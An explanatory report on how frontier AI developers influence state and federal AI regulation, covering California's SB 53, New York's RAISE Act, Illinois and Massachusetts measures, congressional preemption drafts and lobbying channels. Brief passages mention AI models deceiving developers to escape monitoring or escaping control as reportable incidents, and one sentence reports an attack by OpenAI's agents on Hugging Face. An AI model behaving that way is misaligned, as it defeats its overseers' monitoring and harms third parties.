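# How frontier AI companies influence regulation, and how much time governments have to legislate

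## Who makes the rules for frontier AI, and how companies take part

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, agency rules and official agreements that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. The best known of these few companies, called frontier developers, are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Governments began writing rules for them in earnest in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the companies took part from the start. OpenAI openly called for a licensing system that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

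A law needs a more precise test than "most capable", and legislators have mostly chosen computing power. California's main statute on the subject, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. New York uses the same two thresholds.

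The European Union starts its strictest duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The count is uncertain because outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing a company used. It includes no Anthropic model above the higher threshold, yet Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Anthropic among the developers that must register under New York's law.

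### Who can bind a developer

Congress has the widest reach because it can impose duties nationwide and override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption is express when the federal statute states it, and implied when a court infers it, for instance because a company could not obey both laws at once. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A discussion draft is bill text that legislators publish for comment before formally introducing it.

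The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order cannot put a new duty on a private company unless the Constitution or a statute already supplies the power. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states whose laws were "onerous". After Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, officials considered making government review a condition of release, but the June 2026 order only asked companies to provide access voluntarily.

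Federal agencies can act more forcefully where an old statute already gives them authority. According to CSIS, on June 12, 2026, the government blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, by using export controls, which required no new AI law.

States can legislate wherever Congress has not preempted them, and three have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. If those laws or penalties are challenged, courts decide whether to uphold them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds any developer that markets a model in the EU, and the EU's AI Office can also place a smaller model in the Act's strictest tier. The Act's duties for frontier models are broadly worded, so a voluntary Code of Practice details how companies that sign it will comply.

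### From draft bill to enforceable duty

Anyone can write a bill, but only a legislator can introduce one. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, as the bill's "source". A company can also draft a bill or comment on a discussion draft. The text is easiest to change at this stage because nobody has yet defended it in public.

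Legislative committees hear witnesses and rewrite clauses, and companies offer them both testimony and replacement wording. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire third-party auditors, outside evaluators who check a developer's safety claims using access to its systems or records. The requirement would have begun only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final text omits it and requires developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. New York's bill also lost its audit clause, after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". This sequence of events is consistent with company influence, but does not by itself prove that companies caused either deletion.

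Both chambers must then pass the same text. SB 53 entered the California Senate on January 7, 2025, passed there on May 28 and passed the Assembly on September 12, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At this stage, companies focus on members whose votes are in doubt. The US Senate's rules favor a bill's opponents, because most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block it.

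Once a state legislature passes a bill, a company has to persuade one person, the governor. In September 2024, after strong industry pushback, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In New York, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a promise from lawmakers to amend it. Her signing memorandum objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Bargaining over the content continued for nine months after the legislature's vote, until the amended version, much closer to California's law, became final on March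 27, 2026.

A signed law may not take effect right away. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), less than a year after it was introduced. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. Companies can ask for a later date, and they can use the interval to seek a federal law that would preempt the state one before it takes effect. These delays take up part of what later sections call the legislative window, the time between now and the point after which a safeguard would come too late to work. The length of that window depends on when powerful AI arrives, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Forecasts of that arrival are called timelines.

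Agencies fill in the details of legislation. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and lets it write regulations, including further reporting requirements. Companies comment on proposed regulations, and they often know more about the technology than the officials who read their comments. The California, New York and Illinois laws each let a state agency recognize an equivalent or stricter federal standard, which a developer may then follow in place of certain state duties. A company that helps shape a federal standard may therefore change its state duties without anyone amending the state's law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that such clauses also make implied preemption less likely.

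The last stage is enforcement. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, for example when a developer hides an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A company can settle, contest the facts or challenge the law itself in court. It can also pay the penalty, which for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for counting as a "large" developer.

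### Six channels of influence

Companies use some of these openings publicly and others less visibly. Doing so is not necessarily regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry deliberately shifts rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and toward its own. A company may push for a rule that serves both interests.

Lobbying is the most familiar channel, and it does not always aim at less regulation. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI emailed several congressional offices, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The same day, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements.

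Companies also give legislators bill text, or something close to it. While several states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework and offered it to legislators as a model for state, federal or international rules. The laws that followed share the proposal's central element, a published safety framework, but differ from it in other ways. CSIS compared the proposal with eight other frameworks and found that all eight included security measures to protect a model from theft, which Anthropic's proposal left out.

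Campaign money influences who holds office and what lawmakers fear. Much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), the AI industry group Leading the Future backed the losing side in South Carolina in November 2026, the only competitive race it entered.

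Agreements with government are a fourth route, since they can settle matters that no statute covers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examines models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. No general law required the companies to agree to this testing. When a company sells a model to the government, the contract may also limit how officials can use it. The government can respond by designating the company a supply chain risk, a finding that it endangers national security, which bars its products from certain government systems and contracts.

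Companies also take part by making voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that no law requires them to keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's legislature later noted in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers already did this as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law made the practice compulsory in the form the companies had given it.

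The last channel is control of technical information. Developers run many of the tests, keep the records and decide what outsiders see. SB 53 only partly limits that control. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. Companies send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the statute, according to AGORA's copy, exempts those summaries from California's public records law. Legislators assessing whether the law is working will depend heavily on what the companies chose to measure.

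### What binds developers in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Three states have enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Of these, only California's SB 53 already applies. New York's portal opened on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 and requires third-party audits. California has since passed two more laws, on independent verification and on auditors, with main deadlines in 2028 and 2029. Developers that market their models in the European Union must also comply with the AI Act, which covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws. Federal testing before release remains voluntary.

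### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. By December 4, they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still undecided (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). They will hold 56 Senate seats to 44 (The National, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska to secure 56-44 Senate majority for Democrats*, 2026). The new Congress convenes at noon on January 3, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Democrats Will Hold Majorities in Both Chambers of Congress*, 2026). Bills still pending when the old Congress ends will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

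Democrats will then chair the committees and be able to subpoena companies without Republican help, but they will need that help to pass a law. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026), published the day after the election, points out that four Republican senators would have to join a united Democratic caucus to reach 60 votes, and that President Trump keeps his veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats are 30 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

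### Three views of the companies' role

The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a single, light set of national rules that overrides state laws, so that developers do not face different duties in each state. Others want binding duties on the largest developers now, from the states if necessary. Governor JB Pritzker took this position when he signed the Illinois law and called many in Washington "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. A third camp objects to letting companies draft the rules that will govern them. Its central worry, which Haven (2026) discusses in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, is that the industry's money and access have long swayed legislators of both parties.

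## The case for one national rulebook

The Trump administration, OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations such as TechNet all want one set of national rules. They agree that federal law should override, or "preempt", state laws on how companies develop AI, but they disagree about how much federal law should require. The White House has mostly wanted few new duties, while by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements. Preemption can therefore mean replacing state rules with federal ones or just removing the state rules.

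### Why companies want a single rule

A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. It cannot realistically train a separate one for California, so a California rule about training or testing also affects the model people use in Texas. If state rules differ, the developer has to meet the strictest rule on each point or keep its product out of some states. Either way, its lawyers and engineers spend time reconciling definitions, deadlines and forms.

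The White House has defended preemption by citing more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but that count overstates the burden. Most bills die, and many cover subjects that a frontier safety law would not touch, such as faked images or government purchasing. The three state laws aimed at frontier developers are also very similar. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". The companies have a stronger argument about future laws. Illinois requires audits that New York does not, and more states could add their own versions.

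Another argument concerns democratic accountability. California's legislators answer only to Californians, but their laws also affect users and companies in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to deal with this kind of problem. Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even without a federal statute, because they burden commerce in other states too heavily. That claim would be hard to win in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Companies that want to eliminate state AI laws will therefore probably need Congress to act.

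Competition with China comes up in almost every version of the case. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that with fifty different state laws the United States could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She did not estimate how large the delay would be. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI can afford to publish a safety framework. A rule that delayed a release for months would cost it far more, but none of the three state frontier laws makes developers wait for approval.

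Small firms have a better complaint, because a startup with ten employees needs nearly as much legal advice to understand a statute as a company with ten thousand. But the frontier laws don't apply to most startups, since few can train a model with 10^26 operations. The complaint applies better to laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which reached much smaller companies and which Trump singled out for criticism in his December 2025 order.

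The best argument for national rules is about national security and has little to do with compliance costs. Bullock makes it despite opposing the main proposal's preemption clause. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to handle it, because states lack the staff, the expertise and the constitutional role. Federal agencies cannot build the capacity to do this within months, so they should start now.

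Bullock gives two examples of what states struggle to do. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in brief, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency that licensed auditors and set minimum standards could prevent that.

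### Attempts at preemption, 2025–2026

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Senators reworked it into a condition on federal broadband money to fit the special rules for budget bills. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. A compromise to cut the period to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Its supporters had offered no federal safety rules in exchange, and Bullock says it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

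House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption by adding it to the defense authorization bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it is a convenient place to attach measures that might fail alone. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, but the leaders did not find enough support and left preemption out in early December.

Trump then signed the executive order of December 11, 2025. It threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of funds, and directed the White House science office to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026). The order could not repeal state laws, but officials could lobby state legislators. In Utah, the White House sent a letter calling a frontier AI bill sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia "unfixable,"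 and the bill then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the letter mattered. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it treated as an interstate matter, and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general fraud laws, their protections for children, and control over their own purchases of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The framework was more specific than the 2025 moratorium about what states could keep, but it still proposed few duties for frontier developers in return.

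### What the Great American AI Act would have required

Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft that paired preemption with safety duties and also covered cybersecurity, research and the workforce.

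The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and New York to identify frontier models and large frontier developers. It counts the computing used for later training and fine-tuning as well as for the original run. Unlike California's SB 53, it excludes companies with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year.

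Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

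Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model from theft. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, would also publish a report with each new model, giving its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. Developers could make much the same redactions as under SB 53.

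A developer that discovered a serious safety incident would have 15 days to report it to CAISI, the federal testing body. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Incidents would include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, and failure of the measures meant to reduce risk.

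Twice a year, large developers would hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sets no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short. But the draft makes auditors immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm and exempts their reports from public records requests.

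Violations would cost up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who signed up to receive the safety reports. But Bullock found that although a developer could be fined for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records, the draft did not clearly require it to act on the auditor's recommendations. The whistleblower protections were also weak, since they covered employees who reported violations of federal law but not those who reported dangers that were legal.

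### Which state laws the draft would override

The draft would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The word "any" makes this clause much wider than the rest of the draft. The new federal safety duties apply only to companies with frontier models, but the clause would also stop states from regulating the development of smaller models, for which the frontier safety provisions offer no replacement rules.

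The draft leaves three areas to the states. They could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud statutes, and people could still sue under common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. States could also regulate what happens after a company releases a model. The draft defines development as both training a model and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds.

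Most or all of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would almost certainly be unenforceable. A law about how employers use AI to screen job applicants would probably survive. Other laws are harder to classify. For example, California requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and a court could see that as regulating either the development of a model or its release.

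Some commentators read the clause as covering only the three frontier laws and others like them. Bullock would accept preemption that narrow, because federal disclosure, audits and incident reports would replace the state versions one for one. But he doubts that a court would read the clause that way. "Specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so its meaning has no firm precedent. He therefore called the draft "net-negative as written", though he considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He urged Congress to pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

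This objection is more serious than a general dislike of preemption because it accepts most of the argument for federal rules. Its weakness is that it depends on a guess about how courts would read an untested phrase. But the drafters could remove the doubt by naming the subjects they want to preempt, and a company that only wants to avoid duplicate safety laws would lose little if they did.

### From discussion draft to FRONTIER Act

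Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes changes that address some of the critics' objections.

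The main change is to preemption. States could no longer put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The bill expressly lets states keep laws that protect minors, and lets them regulate companies that use AI systems. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the preemption clause targets closely related state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. This is close to the one-for-one trade Bullock had described as reasonable.

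The wording still has two problems. The word "new" could let California argue that SB 53 survives because it was already in force, although the summary names SB 53 as a target. The July bill also drops the June draft's three-year limit, after which Congress would have had to vote again to keep state laws blocked. They would instead stay blocked unless Congress voted to unblock them.

The bill ties coverage to spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, but only very large ones would need a licensed outside body to judge whether those frameworks are adequate. Representative Scott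 Franklin, a Florida Republican, said this would spare "the startups and innovators" (quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the bill doesn't let it lower them. That could become a weakness if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. The list of reportable incidents also changes. A failed safety measure would no longer count on its own, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring would count in some circumstances.

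The July bill is much stronger than the draft in one respect. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

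In return, developers would be assured that federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. In June, the government had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable so broadly that Anthropic in effect had to withdraw public access, according to Bullock, and the company had no way to contest the decision first. Under the bill, a developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the government would have to justify its order.

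The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. House committees had by then approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

### Federal ceilings and state floors

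A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Companies want a ceiling because a floor would let each of the fifty states add its own requirements. Critics reply that a ceiling would stop states from experimenting. The June draft is good evidence for their view, because some of its disclosure provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, California could not have enforced SB 53, and federal drafters would have had no working state law to learn from.

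Supporters of a single standard can accept this and still argue that experiments should end once they have produced a good rule. That is a fair argument for disclosure and incident reports, because three states have reached similar rules and a federal agency could bring more staff and better access to classified information to enforcing them. It is less convincing for audits, because Illinois's requirement does not take effect until 2027 and nobody yet knows which kind works.

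A ceiling also makes safety depend on one federal department. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the department wrote weak rules, states could not write stricter ones. The June draft and the July bill both let state attorneys general sue to enforce the federal duties, which helps if federal officials ignore violations but not if the duties themselves are too weak. Bullock replies that even a poorly run federal program would give later officials legal powers they now lack. But until those officials took office, a ceiling would leave the public with neither good federal rules nor state ones.

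The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause also has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal frameworks. California could lose much of SB 53 months before the federal duties replaced it. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal rules apply. The delay would add little work for the companies, since they already comply with California's law.

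### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has also sought uniform rules without waiting for Congress. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". Large states pass matching laws that together work as a national standard, which Congress can later adopt, whereas in ordinary preemption Congress writes a rule that overrides state laws. In August 2025, before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had made safety agreements with the federal government or signed the European code of practice.

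The approach has had some success, whether or not OpenAI deserves the credit. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois used many of the same provisions. But this also weakens the case for preemption, because a company gains less from overriding state laws as they become more alike.

Matching laws can also spread a rule that favors developers, as some feared would happen with an Illinois bill OpenAI supported in 2026. The bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

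OpenAI presented the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping AI available to people and businesses. The bill rests on a reasonable idea, that a company that follows known safety rules should have some assurance that a jury will not later hold it to stricter ones. Without that assurance, fifty state court systems could produce the same patchwork of rules as fifty legislatures.

But SB 3444 required very little of developers in exchange for protection from liability. Publishing a report does not make a model safe, and a merely careless developer would have kept its protection. Victims of a disaster with 100 casualties could not have sued for negligence, although someone injured in a small accident still could. Anthropic opposed the bill. The frontier law that Illinois enacted that year, SB 315, requires outside audits of developers. The House draft of June 2026 also treated liability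 differently, giving auditors broad immunity but leaving developers open to lawsuits under state common law.

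## The case for binding duties on the largest developers now

Anthropic, the legislators behind the state frontier laws and several safety groups want the largest developers to have legal duties now, imposed by the states if Congress is not ready. Most would also welcome a federal law, but they disagree with supporters of a single national rulebook about timing. They want Congress to pass strong duties before it overrides any state duties, and states to keep legislating in the meantime.

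The legislators include Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. The safety groups include Encode and the Secure AI Project. Supporters disagree about how strict the rules should be. In 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, then told the governor that the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

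### Why supporters do not want to wait

Safety testing costs money and can delay a release, so a company that tests carefully can lose customers to one that does not. *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (Anthropic, 2025) warned that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. If every large developer has the same duty, none gains by cutting back on what the duty covers.

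Anthropic gave no example of a company that had already cut back. The evidence is better for a milder claim, that voluntary promises produce uneven results. California's legislature found that developers reported inconsistently, and xAI published only a thin framework. A disclosure law only partly fixes this, because it makes each developer follow the framework it wrote, and a thin framework contains few commitments.

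Supporters also argue that a few companies create most of the risk. The disasters these laws address, such as engineered weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, are most plausible with the most capable models, which few companies can train. A legislature can therefore regulate a handful of firms and leave thousands of others alone. This approach works only while dangerous capability requires enormous computing power. Anthropic acknowledged in its endorsement that a computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

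Another argument for acting now is that governments are already behind. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on AI Exponential* that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that Barry Finegold, the state senator behind Massachusetts's proposal, said AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. He was speaking at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop.

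Congress has argued about preemption since May 2025 without imposing any new duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect within a year of its introduction. A state law passed too early is also fairly easy to replace, because Congress can override it.

### What the four state measures require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws, and the Massachusetts Senate has passed a fourth measure inside a larger bill.

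| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same computing threshold; heavier duties for large developers | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California | Risk reports |
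| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | Not final |
| Outside checks | No duty; developers disclose any they use | No duty; developers disclose any they use | Annual third-party audit | Regular assessment by independent evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations | Not final |
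| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enacted; takes effect in 2027 | In negotiation between the two chambers |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with the June discussion draft in Congress, notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or property loss. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The state may therefore never learn of a near miss. The fines could exceed the sums in the table, because none of the three enacted laws clearly limits a continuing violation to one fine a day.

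New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. New York's law is the weakest of the three on whistleblowers, as CSIS found no protection for them in the RAISE Act. California protects them, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) uses California's narrow definition, an employee "responsible for assessing, managing or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who discovered a danger might not qualify.

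The Massachusetts proposal would go furthest on outside checks. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes it as requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, whereas an audit can stop at whether a company followed its own rules. Press reports disagree about how often the tests would take place. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that they would occur every four months, three times as often as the audits in Illinois.

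The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), an economic development bill published on July 16, authorizes $325.1 million in borrowing and includes a section on frontier developers. An amendment a week later added requirements for risk reports and independent verification. The House had already passed its own version, 148 to 2, with no frontier AI provisions.

Six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. If they don't agree by January 5, 2027, when the session ends, the bill dies. Mendelsohn notes that the bill was still unresolved on December 3, and that the House budget chief had said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation. The AI provisions could therefore fail because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

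### How Anthropic moved beyond disclosure

Anthropic has backed stricter state measures over time. On September 8, 2025, five days before the bill's final passage, it endorsed SB 53, a disclosure-based bill. The company also listed improvements it wanted later: better coverage of powerful models, more detail about tests, and power for regulators to update the rules. The list did not include mandatory outside audits, although Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) had argued for outside testing.

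In 2026, Anthropic opposed the liability shield in Illinois and then supported the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluators. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, wrote that the Massachusetts text "raises the bar on AI safety" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI and Google opposed the AI provisions. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country.

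These endorsements are useful to sponsors because a frontier company's support makes it harder for its competitors to call a duty unworkable. OpenAI also changed its position. It had urged California to accept federal or European commitments instead of the state's own rules, but a year later it told Massachusetts lawmakers to consider annual audits like those in Illinois. Anthropic's support may have contributed to the change, and so may the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face during that year.

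Anthropic (2026) explained its new position in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June: "Self-assessment is not enough." A developer that assesses itself chooses the tests, writes the conclusions and decides what to redact, and readers of the published report cannot tell what is missing. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would still test their own models, but within six months of a law's enactment each would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and use the company's most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

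Anthropic admits that there is no mature industry of such evaluators yet. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. The remedies it suggests include licensing, shared industry funding, and government ratings, with highly rated evaluators assigned to developers at random.

The framework is stricter than the enacted state laws in other ways too. Its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, and it covers companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to protect their models from theft, a duty missing from Anthropic's earlier proposal. Anthropic also wants "a way to block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks,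 though it offers legislators a range of options for doing this.

### The federal bill that leaked

Anthropic also circulated a confidential federal bill to a few congressional offices. Senators were negotiating their own bill at the time, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). Politico published Anthropic's text on October 16, 2026. A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On the three points that drew the most criticism, the bill was weaker than the framework or took the framework's mildest option.

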